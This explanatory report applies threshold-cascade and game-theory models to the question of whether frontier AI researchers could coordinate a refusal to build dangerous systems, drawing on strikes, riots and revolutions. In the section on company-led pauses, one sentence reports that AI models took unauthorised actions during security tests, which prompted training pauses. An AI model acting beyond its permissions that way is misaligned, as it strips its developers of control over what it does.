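# Threshold cascades and coordinated refusal to build dangerous AI

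## What is a coordinated refusal, and why is it hard to start?

A coordinated refusal happens when people who do the same kind of work refuse to continue it, each partly because the others are refusing. A strike is a familiar example. Synthetic biologists also recently agreed to halt work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules) because they could not rule out a catastrophe. In AI, the people who might refuse are the researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists of them usually also include xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

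Many of these researchers think some of their industry's work is dangerous, but most of them keep doing it. This is partly because they disagree about the danger, and partly because a researcher who refuses alone gives up a lot and seems to achieve nothing.

### Which work, and who calls it dangerous

One objection is that people may be unable to control the systems being built. Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (AI that far outstrips people and improves its own design) (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment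 (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are.

Estimates like Hubinger's are rough. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from AI. The figure was 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. A narrower question should not produce a higher probability, so the survey is better evidence of widespread worry than of any particular level of risk.

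The other main objection is to military use. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) distinguishes her from the researchers who quit over what AI might do in the future. Alex Turner describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he fought the company's Pentagon deal before he left.

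Many people reject one or both objections. The chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train most of these models, argues for running "as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown (Kahn, *Push for AI regulation mounts*, 2026). The technology critic Brian Merchant argues in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) that talk of extinction puts Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to maximize their profits. Some researchers who do fear extinction think that their own project is harmless, or that the benefits of advanced AI outweigh the risk.

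A person who would walk out over a Pentagon contract may not be worried about superintelligence, and vice versa, so a coordinated refusal needs a stated target. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that people in the United States worry more about existential risk than about contracts with war departments. The target can be narrower than all AI. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes the case in which researchers agree not to build certain systems until those systems no longer pose catastrophic risks.

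### Forms of refusal, from cheap to expensive

In this report, refusal means declining to do a given kind of work. A person can refuse by turning down a project, striking, pledging not to take part, or resigning.

Signing an open letter falls just short of refusal, since the signer can keep working afterwards. It is the least demanding form of protest, but some people evidently still feel they have something to lose by it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 1,134 employees who signed a July 2026 letter asking for the means to slow AI development, 267 of them anonymously.

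A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only if a stated number of others make the same promise, so a person who signs gives up little at first and may never have to act. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes such a pledge, under which researchers would stop advancing AI capabilities for some months once enough of their peers at every frontier company had signed. They could choose how to stop, whether by taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but working only on safety projects.

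Refusing a project can have almost no consequences or can end a career, depending on the manager. Organisers of a union drive at DeepMind's London office told Steinhorn that they hope to bargain for the right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. The company's legal position is that employees can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. The union does not yet have standing to bargain for this right. On November 12, 2026, two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).

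A strike is a bigger sacrifice, because strikers give up pay and risk retaliation, and it does little unless many people join. Liguori held a kind of one-person strike the day after Google announced its classified contract with the Pentagon. She stopped work by combining sick leave with holiday, in what Biddle calls a "personal sick-out".

Resignation requires the greatest sacrifice and is the hardest to undo. People who resign lose their salary, often unvested shares, and any say in what their colleagues do next. Foreign staff in the United States on an H-1B work visa have 60 days to find another sponsor. DeepMind's contract also bars its researchers from disparaging the company for life, though Steinhorn reports that the company now plans to amend the contract after Liguori made it public.

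A coordinated refusal differs from a pause that a company decides on. When management halts a training run, the staff keep their jobs and don't defy anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for AI developers, has four versions, ranging from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to test models and stop if dangerous capabilities are found. In each version the decision rests with developers, an auditor or the law, and employees have no part in it.

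Companies can also abandon commitments to stop. *'Gambling with our lives'* (The Korea Times, 2026) noted that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks. Refusal by employees matters most where management would otherwise continue development.

### Why refusing alone looks pointless

A researcher who drops a project she thinks is dangerous takes a certain and immediate personal loss. The benefit, if there is one, is that the project slows slightly, and she shares that benefit with everyone on Earth. The benefit is even smaller if her employer can give the work to somebody else, a problem called replaceability.

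Competition between companies makes a refusal harder to start. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as people who understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Marks also said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Anyone who accepts this theory will think refusing is harmful, because it leaves the work to someone more careless.

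*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* starts from the guess that many researchers stay because they feel powerless on their own, and its first proposed step is a survey to find out what would make them act. DeepMind's organisers feel less powerless. They told Steinhorn, whose newsletter is sympathetic to them, that the company cannot easily replace its researchers and worries a good deal about losing them. But this leverage comes from acting as a group, since a company that would struggle to lose two hundred researchers can usually get by without one.

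People are also tempted to free-ride, which means leaving the burden of a joint action to others while sharing in its benefit. If a refusal makes the world safer, those who stayed in their jobs and kept their salaries are safer too.

### Three games with the same stakes

Game theory distinguishes problems that are easy to confuse. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, both want a project stopped. A complete stop adds 4 to each researcher's payoff, and refusing subtracts 3 from the payoff of whoever refuses, in arbitrary units. The three tables below differ only in how much of the stop each refusal achieves. They show Ana's payoffs, and Ben's situation is the same.

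In the prisoner's dilemma, each refusal achieves half of the stop, worth 2 to both researchers.

| Ana's payoff | Ben refuses | Ben keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | 1 | −1 |
| Ana keeps working | 2 | 0 |

Ana is better off by 1 if she keeps working, whatever Ben does. Ben reasons the same way, so in this pure case of free-riding both keep working and get 0, although both would get 1 if they refused together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the model to the companies, which might all be safer if they all slowed down, but any company that slows alone risks losing.

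In the assurance game, each person prefers to join if enough others will, and otherwise to stay out. Here the project stops only if both researchers refuse, because either one can finish it alone.

| Ana's payoff | Ben refuses | Ben keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | 1 | −3 |
| Ana keeps working | 0 | 0 |

Now, if Ben refuses, Ana wants to refuse too rather than exploit him. But refusing alone would be disastrous for her, while working is safe. Both refusing and both working are stable outcomes, so two people who would gladly stop together can keep working indefinitely.

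In the volunteer's dilemma, a single refusal is enough. Perhaps one researcher's public exit would set off an official inquiry that halts the project.

| Ana's payoff | Ben refuses | Ben keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | 1 | 1 |
| Ana keeps working | 4 | 0 |

Ana would rather refuse than have nobody refuse, but she would much rather Ben did it. If they can't settle who goes, each may leave it to chance. Their choices balance when each refuses with a probability of one quarter, because each then gains equally from refusing and holding back. The chance that both hold back is three quarters times three quarters, or about 56 percent. By the same reasoning, the chance that nobody refuses rises to almost 75 percent in a group of 100 researchers.

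Suppose now that Ana becomes more confident in Ben. Let *p* be the probability, as she sees it, that he will refuse. Her gain from refusing, compared with working, is:

- −1 in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever *p* is
- 4*p* − 3 in the assurance game
- 1 − 4*p* in the volunteer's dilemma

Ana's gain from refusing rises with *p* only in the assurance game. There, she refuses once she is more than 75 percent sure that Ben will, without anyone having to pay her, threaten her or bind her to a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, even complete trust in Ben doesn't change her choice, so something has to alter the payoffs, such as a penalty for continuing to work or a fund that brings the cost of refusing below 2. In the volunteer's dilemma, the surer Ana is that Ben will refuse, the more reason she has to keep working, so they need an agreement about who goes first.

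This confidence is still hard to get, because Ben faces the same table and Ana knows he will refuse only if he is sure enough of her. Common knowledge would solve this problem. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. It would also help if refusing were less risky. If Ana stood to lose 1 instead of 3 by refusing, she would need to be only 25 percent sure of Ben.

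Nobody has measured which game AI researchers are playing, and the answer probably differs from person to person. A conditional pledge suits people in an assurance game. A researcher who would be happiest if her colleagues stopped while she carried on is in one of the other two games, and better information about her colleagues will not persuade her to stop.

### Thresholds, cascades and tipping points

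Real workplaces have hundreds or thousands of people, and some need more reassurance than others before they join a refusal. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the standard way to describe these differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does. At that point, the person begins to see more benefits than drawbacks in joining.

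A person's threshold therefore depends on their circumstances as well as their convictions. Granovetter used strikes as one example. Being one of only a few strikers is risky, so he expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. Similarly, a researcher on a work visa at an AI company would probably wait for more colleagues to refuse than an equally worried citizen with savings would.

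An instigator is a person with a threshold of zero, who acts even if nobody else does. Liguori, who staged a sick-out alone, fits this description. She told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to stay, and for somebody in that position, continuing to work can be worse than leaving.

A threshold cascade is a chain of refusals in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before they will, and each group of joiners meets the thresholds of the next. For example, an instigator refuses, then a colleague who was waiting for one other person joins, then someone who was waiting for two. The cascade stops when nobody left is willing to join at its current size. Some cascades also have a tipping point, a level of participation above which they keep growing without further help and below which they shrink, as early joiners see how few they are and return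 to work.

A growing refusal can pass through all three games. At the start, somebody has to go first, and everyone hopes it will be someone else. In the middle, people mostly need to know that enough others will join. Later, once enough people have joined for the refusal to succeed, one more person adds little but still makes the full sacrifice, so people are again tempted to free-ride. The sociologists Macy and Evtushenko add another obstacle, the fear of social disapproval, which can act at any stage.

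Granovetter thought threshold models were most useful for cases where people on average strongly favour an action but nobody takes it. An AI company could be such a case. One worry in the proposal for a conditional pledge is that the public sees researchers still working and concludes that the risks are modest, when many of those researchers may be waiting for one another to act.

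## How does a threshold cascade work?

Granovetter's model uses the number of people at each threshold to predict how many will end up joining an action. He did not try to explain why one person needs ten others to join first and another needs none.

### The rule

Suppose 20 people at a company are refusing today. The number refusing tomorrow will equal the number of people with a threshold of 20 or lower, because 20 refusals are enough only for them.

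Let *F*(*x*) be the number of people with a threshold of *x* or lower, which statisticians call the cumulative distribution of thresholds. Let *r*(*t*) be the number refusing after *t* rounds. Then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

At the start nobody is refusing, so the first round brings in *F*(0) people, the instigators. Putting that number back into *F* gives the number refusing in the second round, and so on. The cascade ends at an equilibrium, a number *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone willing to refuse at that point is already refusing.

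Granovetter's example was a riot. A hundred people are standing in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, and the riot shrinks from 100 people to one. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

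*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition. For everyone in a group of *N* to join, more than *L* people must have thresholds of *L* or lower, for every *L* from 0 to *N* − 1. The cascade stops at the first *L* for which this is false. In the altered crowd, it stops at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

Gaps like this are common in groups that come together by chance. Granovetter imagined a city where 1 percent of people have each threshold from 0 to 99 and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of these crowds contain no instigator, and another 14 percent contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of the crowds have at most one rioter. Guaranteeing one instigator doesn't help much. A formula in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*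 (Fontanari 2026) implies that if the other 99 thresholds are random and evenly spread, the chance that everyone joins is 1 in 100.

### Schelling's diagram

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) drew the same idea as a graph in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The horizontal axis shows how many people are taking part, or how many everyone expects to take part. The vertical axis shows how many would then be willing to take part. A curve plots the second number against the first, and a diagonal line marks the points where the two are equal.

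Where the curve is above the diagonal, more people are willing to take part than are doing so, so participation grows. Where it is below, some participants would rather stop, so participation shrinks. In *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, Kearns (2018) teaches students to trace the process by going from the starting number up to the curve, across to the diagonal, then up or down to the curve again, and repeating the last two steps.

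The curve *F* is often S-shaped, because few people have very low or very high thresholds. An S-shaped curve can cross the diagonal three times, as in an example from the lecture chapter *Threshold Models* (2009). In a group of ten, nine people have thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and the tenth will never join.

| People expected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
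| People willing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If everyone expects five participants, seven people are willing to take part. Once seven take part, eight are willing, and then nine, where the number settles. If everyone expects three participants, only two people are willing, and the number then falls to one and to zero. Four is the tipping point between these outcomes because exactly four people are willing when four are expected.

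Zero and nine are stable equilibria, and four is an unstable one. An equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, so that small disturbances die out. It is unstable if the curve crosses from below to above, because one extra participant then makes more than one other person willing to join, and a small disturbance grows.

This group has no instigator, so participation stays at zero if the group is left alone, even though nine of its ten members would take part if enough others did. Schelling wrote that people in this position need enough others to move to get them "over the hump". Where everyone prefers the higher equilibrium, he thought that talking to each other and coming to expect the switch might be enough.

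According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling looked for all the equilibria a group could have, while Granovetter asked which one it would reach starting with no participants. The difference matters to an organiser because recruiting one person at a time leads to the first stable equilibrium, which may have very few participants. If enough people start together to pass the tipping point, the group can reach the higher equilibrium.

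In a follow-up with the same title, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) calculate how big that starting group would have to be if most thresholds were near 50 percent and few were near 0 or 100. If 10 percent of people are committed from the start, the cascade stops at a sixth of the population. If one ninth are committed, it stops at a quarter. With any more than one ninth, everyone joins. These figures are exact only for a very large population. In a smaller one, thresholds vary by chance, so a starting group of the same size might succeed in one company and fail in another.

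### The same average with a different spread

Granovetter's second example shows that the jump doesn't depend on carefully arranged thresholds. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 25. He then varied the standard deviation, or spread, of the thresholds while keeping the average fixed.

When thresholds vary little, almost everyone's is close to 25, so hardly anyone starts and nobody follows. As the spread increases, a few people have thresholds near zero, and the final turnout rises slowly to about six people. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, turnout jumps to nearly 100.

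In the diagram, the S-curve now starts slightly above the diagonal, because there are some instigators, and then dips below it. The cascade stops where the curve first crosses the diagonal. A wider spread of thresholds lifts this part of the curve, and at a standard deviation of about 12.2 the dip only just touches the diagonal. Beyond that, the cascade continues until almost everyone has joined. The rule gives a turnout of about four people at a standard deviation of 12, and nearly everyone at 12.3.

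Widening the spread further reduces the turnout again, towards 50, because more people have thresholds above 100 and never join. Granovetter could find no obvious sociological reason for the jump. A few people entering or leaving the crowd could cause it, and nobody would think to look for such a small cause. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on abrupt change, applies the same result to new technologies and social norms, which can spread to everyone or to nobody even if average preferences stay the same.

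### A company of 100 researchers

Now suppose that a company employs 100 researchers, with these invented thresholds for refusing a project:

| Threshold | Researchers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 15 | 20 | 38 |
| 50 | 62 | 100 |

Three instigators refuse first. Five people were waiting for three refusals, so they join, which makes eight. Eight is enough for the next ten people, bringing the total to 18. Another 20 were waiting for 15, so they join too. The cascade stops at 38 because the remaining 62 researchers are all waiting for 50.

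If 12 of those 62 lower their thresholds from 50 to 38, they join the 38 already refusing. That brings the total to 50, so the other 50 join too. The average threshold falls only from about 35 to 33.5, but the refusal grows from 38 people to the whole company. If only 11 had lowered their thresholds, the refusal would have stopped at 49 people.

The early steps can fail just as easily. If one of the three instigators is on holiday, the other two refuse and nobody joins them. If one of the five people with a threshold of 3 has left the company, the refusal stops at seven. The step from 18 to 38 has some slack, since the next group needs only 15 people to be refusing.

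To get past 38, an organiser could either try to persuade 12 people to lower their thresholds or get 12 people to refuse at the same moment, on the understanding that the rest would follow. A conditional pledge uses the second approach, which leaves everyone's threshold where it was.

A cascade also depends on whether people are waiting for a number of colleagues to refuse or for a share of them. In a company of 100 the two are the same. Suppose the thresholds are shares, and the company hires 25 new researchers who would never refuse. The three instigators are now 2.4 percent of the staff, but the next five people are waiting for 3 percent, so nobody else joins. Hiring quickly could therefore make a cascade less likely without changing anybody's mind.

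### What the model assumes

In the model, each threshold stays fixed while the cascade is running. Granovetter thought that a person's threshold depends on the situation. A researcher who would sign a letter alongside 10 colleagues might want 60 to join her before she resigned. Thresholds can also change during a cascade. His example was police arriving at a riot, which makes joining riskier but may also make it more attractive to people with strong political views. A threat to dismiss strikers might have both effects at an AI company.

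People also have to see what others are doing. Schelling noted that resigning in protest is necessarily visible, while other choices can be hidden. Suppose five of the ten researchers with a threshold of 8 refuse quietly, perhaps by finding reasons to work on something else. Eighteen people are refusing, but their colleagues can count only 13, so the 20 who are waiting for 15 stay at work. The simple model also gives every colleague equal weight, although people usually pay more attention to their friends. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter.

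The third assumption is that more participants never put anyone off. Granovetter mentions cautious people who would join a riot once half the crowd had joined but leave once more than 90 percent had, for fear of reprisals. Free-riding can have the same effect. Schelling's example is a committee meeting, which is worth attending if it might otherwise lack a quorum, but not if plenty of people are going.

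Suppose that ten of the 20 researchers with a threshold of 15 would go back to work once more than 30 people were refusing, because they thought the refusal had already succeeded. When the number refusing reaches 38, these ten go back to work and it falls to 28. They are then needed again and resume refusing, so the number returns to 38 and keeps alternating between the two.

People in the model respond to the latest count of refusals and don't look ahead. A researcher who could see that her own refusal would bring in ten others might refuse before her threshold was reached. One who expected others to stop refusing might hold back even after her threshold was reached.

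### When chance helps a cascade

Granovetter's people are implausibly precise. Someone with a threshold of 10 never moves when there are nine participants and always moves when there are ten. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this certainty with a probability. If *T* is a person's threshold and *L* is the current level of participation, both as percentages of the group, the chance that the person takes part in the next round is:

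*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

The number *m* sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko mostly used 0.2. At that setting, a person joins about 12 percent of the time if their threshold is 10 points above the current level, and about 2 percent of the time if it is 20 points above. People who have joined can also drop out.

Macy and Evtushenko found that this randomness can make outcomes easier to predict. They simulated 100 groups of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at the point where turnout jumps. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the groups ended with nearly everyone taking part and the rest failed. With some randomness, all the groups reached full participation within 25 rounds.

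The effect of randomness depended heavily on group size. Groups of 1,000 became predictable in about ten rounds, while groups of ten were still almost as unpredictable after 100 rounds as they had been without randomness. A gap in the thresholds stops a cascade only if nobody joins before their threshold is met. In a large group somebody usually does, and the extra participant brings in others. Small groups tend to have wider gaps and fewer people who might join early.

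Randomness can also make up for a lack of instigators, an effect Macy and Evtushenko call "spontaneous instigation." In their simulations, some groups with only moderate interest in acting reached high participation because a few people acted out of character. Without that randomness, these groups would never have started. Randomness also never ruined a simulated cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. They suggest that surprising failures are more likely to come from who happens to be in the group, and surprising successes from people acting unexpectedly.

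Under this rule, the refusal that was permanently stuck at 38 of the company's 100 researchers spreads to almost everyone. With 38 people refusing, each of the 62 holdouts is 12 points short of their threshold and has about an 8 percent chance of joining in the next round. On average about five of them join, which brings the total to roughly 43. The following rounds bring it to about 50, 69 and then 99.

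This result depends on people being able to try refusing, go back to work, and try again, as they might in a series of one-day walkouts. Resignation doesn't work this way because it is hard to reverse and too serious a step to take on a whim. An 8 percent chance per round that someone resigns before enough colleagues have done so seems far too high. The simulated people also act independently, whereas a warning from management could make everybody more cautious at once.

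### People who will never join

In most versions of the model, everyone joins if enough others do. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019) point out in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* that this assumption leads to extreme predictions. If thresholds follow a typical bell curve and there are few instigators, either almost nobody acts or everybody does. In real movements, participation often settles somewhere in between.

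Their solution is to divide the population into people who will certainly act, people who might act, and people who never will. If *A* is the number of certain actors and *C* is the number who might join, the rule becomes:

*R*(*t* + 1) = *A* + *C* × *F*(*R*(*t*))

Here *R*(*t*) is the number acting after *t* rounds, and *F* is the share of the middle group with thresholds at or below that number. The final total is at least *A* and at most *A* + *C*. If some people move from "never" to "might", a forecaster can change *C* and keep the same *F*.

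Suppose that 30 of the company's 62 holdouts would never refuse, no matter how many colleagues did. If 12 of the others lower their thresholds to 38, the number refusing grows to 50 as before, but then only 20 more people join, and it stops at 70. Some of the 30 may think the project is safe, or that stopping it would hand the work to a worse company, and more colleagues refusing would not address either reason.

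Wiedermann and colleagues also ran simulations in which people respond only to their own contacts. In one set, 56 percent of people were open to acting. When each of them needed a fifth of their contacts to act first, a starting group of about 5 percent was enough to bring in nearly all of them. When each needed half, no cascade happened, however large the starting group. When everyone was open to acting, cascades happened even if each person needed half. People who will never act therefore limit how many can join, and they also make it harder for others to reach their thresholds, because they are among those people's contacts.

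These simulations suggest another reason to be careful about calling late joiners reluctant. Everyone in a given simulation joined once the same share of their contacts were acting. Yet some joined when few people in the whole population were acting, and others joined only when many were, some of them because they were on the edge of the network.

### What a survey of attitudes could predict

AI researchers' average worry about their work is a poor guide to whether a refusal would spread. Macy and Evtushenko compare a group in which everyone has a threshold of 1 with a crowd whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. The first group is far more eager, but nobody moves because nobody has a threshold of 0 and would start alone. In the second, everyone joins even though the average threshold is 49.5.

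It would be more useful to ask researchers how many colleagues would have to refuse a particular project before they refused too. Their answers would give a rough estimate of *F*. People may not know their own thresholds, and many would probably answer with a round number such as 10 or 50. Granovetter doubted that someone with a threshold of 17 percent could tell 15 percent participation from 20 percent. No survey is accurate enough to detect a difference like the one in the company of 100, where a single person determined whether 49 people refused or all 100 did.

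Researchers can also infer thresholds from the order in which people joined an earlier action. Granovetter describes a test of this by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first took up family planning. Dozier estimated how thresholds depended on the women's circumstances in 18 of the villages, then used the results to predict what happened in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those circumstances explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. When they explained more than half, it did much better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right. This was not a true forecast, though, because some of the information he used could not have been collected beforehand.

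A past refusal would also reveal less about the people who stayed out. If a refusal stopped at 38 of 100 researchers, an observer would know that the other 62 each needed more than 38 participants, but not whether each needed 39 or would never have joined.

A survey could still set limits on the size of a refusal. The minimum is the number of people who would refuse alone, and the maximum is everyone except those who would never refuse. To test a forecast between these limits, a forecaster can change the survey answers slightly and run the rule again. The forecast has some value if the result stays about the same, but if it jumps from 38 to 100, the forecaster can only say that either could happen.

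Inferring people's beliefs from what a group does is risky too. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or particularly want to do it. They joined in because each was afraid of looking weak in front of the others. Similarly, a mass walkout would not prove that most researchers thought their work was dangerous.

Average opinion should be most informative about low-risk, repeatable actions at a large company, where chance can get a cascade past gaps between people's thresholds. Who is on the team matters much more when the action is resigning from a team of ten.

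## When do private doubts turn into open refusal?

A researcher can respond only to the doubts and refusals she knows about. Refusal could spread through one company while nothing happens at another with the same mix of thresholds, because people at the first company know more about each other's doubts.

### Hiding a private opinion

Preference falsification means misstating one's private views in public because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) to explain why the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised almost everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from abroad, told close associates that the Shah would survive.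 Lenin predicted in Switzerland early in 1917 that the revolution would come too late for his own generation.

In Kuran's model, people weigh their reputation against their integrity when they choose which side to support in public. The reputational reward for supporting a side grows with the number of people already on it. Integrity matters because it is unpleasant to pretend to hold a view. People ignore their effect on the outcome because nobody expects their own stance to decide it.

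A simplified version shows how this produces thresholds. Let *S* be the share of people who openly object to a project, *x* how strongly one person objects in private (from 0 to 1), and *k* how much that person cares about integrity. Suppose that objecting openly is worth *S* + *kx* to them, and going along with the project is worth (1 − *S*) + *k*(1 − *x*). They will object openly once *S* reaches:

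1/2 + *k*(1/2 − *x*)

Someone who is totally opposed (*x* = 1) and cares a lot about integrity (*k* = 1) has a threshold of zero and is an instigator. If *k* is only 0.5, the same person waits until a quarter of the group has spoken up. If everyone in a company were totally opposed but had a *k* of 0.5, they would all vote against the project in a secret ballot, but nobody would object publicly.

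Kuran describes a group's potential for upheaval by how big a jump in expected opposition would start a cascade, and how far the cascade would then go. In one of his examples, a cascade starts only if people come to expect more than 50 percent opposition to the government, and actual opposition then grows to 80 percent. In another, expecting more than 20 percent is enough, and opposition grows to 100 percent. Everyone publicly supports both governments beforehand, so an outsider can't tell which is in more danger.

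In a group that is ready for a cascade, news of how many others privately object can start one, and so can a change in the rewards and penalties for speaking out. For example, publishing an anonymous staff survey might set off a refusal without changing anyone's mind about the danger. A rise in private discontent makes a cascade easier to start, but it can't start one by itself if even the most discontented people are waiting for others. An alarming new model might therefore convince many people of the danger without leading anyone to refuse.

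Kuran's historical evidence shows that these revolutions were surprising. It is weaker evidence that hidden opinions were the reason, since many people could also have changed their minds during the revolution. He also picked revolutions that succeeded, so his cases don't show how often hidden discontent fails to produce one.

### What turnout tells people

In Kuran's model, a bigger crowd makes joining more rewarding. A crowd can also change what people believe about what it is protesting. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied this effect in 42 mass Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991 (*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, 1994).

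The demonstrations grew out of weekly prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church, where about 1,200 people gathered on September 4, 1989, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Joining them took courage because, as Chronik der Wende's *Monday demonstrations* notes, communist countries had always put down comparable protests by force.

Lohmann interprets the demonstrations as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others do. Each East German knew a little about how bad the regime was, and turnout made some of this knowledge public. After that, the regime was no longer viable. The demonstrations then slowly died out, because people had little left to learn from another march.

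In Lohmann's theory, people compare protest turnout with what they expected, and they discount extremists, who would have come anyway. In a hypothetical example, a researcher thinks a project has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous. She believes each moderate colleague has a 60 percent chance of refusing to work on it if it is dangerous, and a 20 percent chance if it is safe. One moderate's refusal is three times as likely if the project is dangerous, so it raises her estimate to 75 percent, and a second raises it to 90 percent. A refusal by a colleague who objects to all AI development would not change her estimate, because that colleague would refuse either way.

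Colleagues who keep working also affect her estimate. It rises to 96 percent if she has three moderate colleagues and all of them refuse, but falls to 17 percent if she has ten and only three refuse, because the other seven keep working. A small refusal can therefore reassure the people who see it. These figures assume that her colleagues decide independently. If one refused only because another did, that refusal should change her estimate very little.

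Karl-Dieter Opp, a sociologist at the University of Leipzig, thought researchers could learn much more about the protesters' attitudes from surveys than from Lohmann's formal model, which he called unrealistic. Surveys from 1990 suggest that protesters overestimated their chance of changing the regime. If so, accurate information might have kept some of them at home. But they answered the surveys after the regime had collapsed, and may have remembered being more confident than they had been. In a review of a book that used Opp's theory, Lohmann called the survey work "exemplary" but criticised both the theory and the data.

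### Knowing that others know

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla would each refuse a project if both the others did. An organiser visits each privately and truthfully reports that the other two are willing. All three now know that everyone is willing, but this isn't enough to make them refuse.

Ana doesn't know whether the organiser has visited Ben. If not, Ben doesn't know that she and Carla are willing to refuse, so he will keep working, and Ana would be refusing without him. She therefore keeps working too, and Ben and Carla reason the same way.

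The organiser could go round again and tell each of them that the others have heard the news. Ana would then know that Ben knows, but not whether he has had his second visit. If he hasn't, he is in the position she was in after her first visit, when she decided to keep working. A third round would leave her with the same doubt about his third visit. A short meeting of all three would remove the doubt, because each would see the others hear the news.

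The game theorist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that an important function of public ceremonies and rallies is to create common knowledge, which people need when each will act only if the others do. This helps to explain why censors are usually hardest on public communication. At an AI company, a message in a channel that everyone reads could create common knowledge that hundreds of private messages could not. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge".

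People don't always need to think through layers of "I know that she knows" before they act together, because they may be willing to act without being certain. In the assurance game described earlier, Ana refuses if she is more than 75 percent sure of success. Suppose everyone knows that the organiser is emailing all three of them, and each email has a 90 percent chance of being read. If Ana reads hers, there is an 81 percent chance that both of the others have read theirs. That is above her threshold, so she refuses, provided she expects them to act on the email if they have read it. In a group of ten where everybody must take part, the chance that the other nine have all read it is only 39 percent, so private messages that work for a small team can fail for a department.

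Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, asked which patterns of friendship create enough shared knowledge for people to act together. In his model, friends tell each other their thresholds, and people join only if they are certain that enough others will. For example, four researchers might each be willing to refuse if two others did. If their friendships form a square, nobody refuses, even though each person talks to two others and so knows two willing colleagues.

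Suppose Ana talks to Ben and Dev but not to Carla, while Ben talks to Ana and Carla. Ana doesn't know whether Carla is willing to refuse. If Carla isn't, Ben would know of only one willing colleague, Ana, and would keep working, so Ana can't count on Ben to refuse. She can't count on Dev for the same reason.

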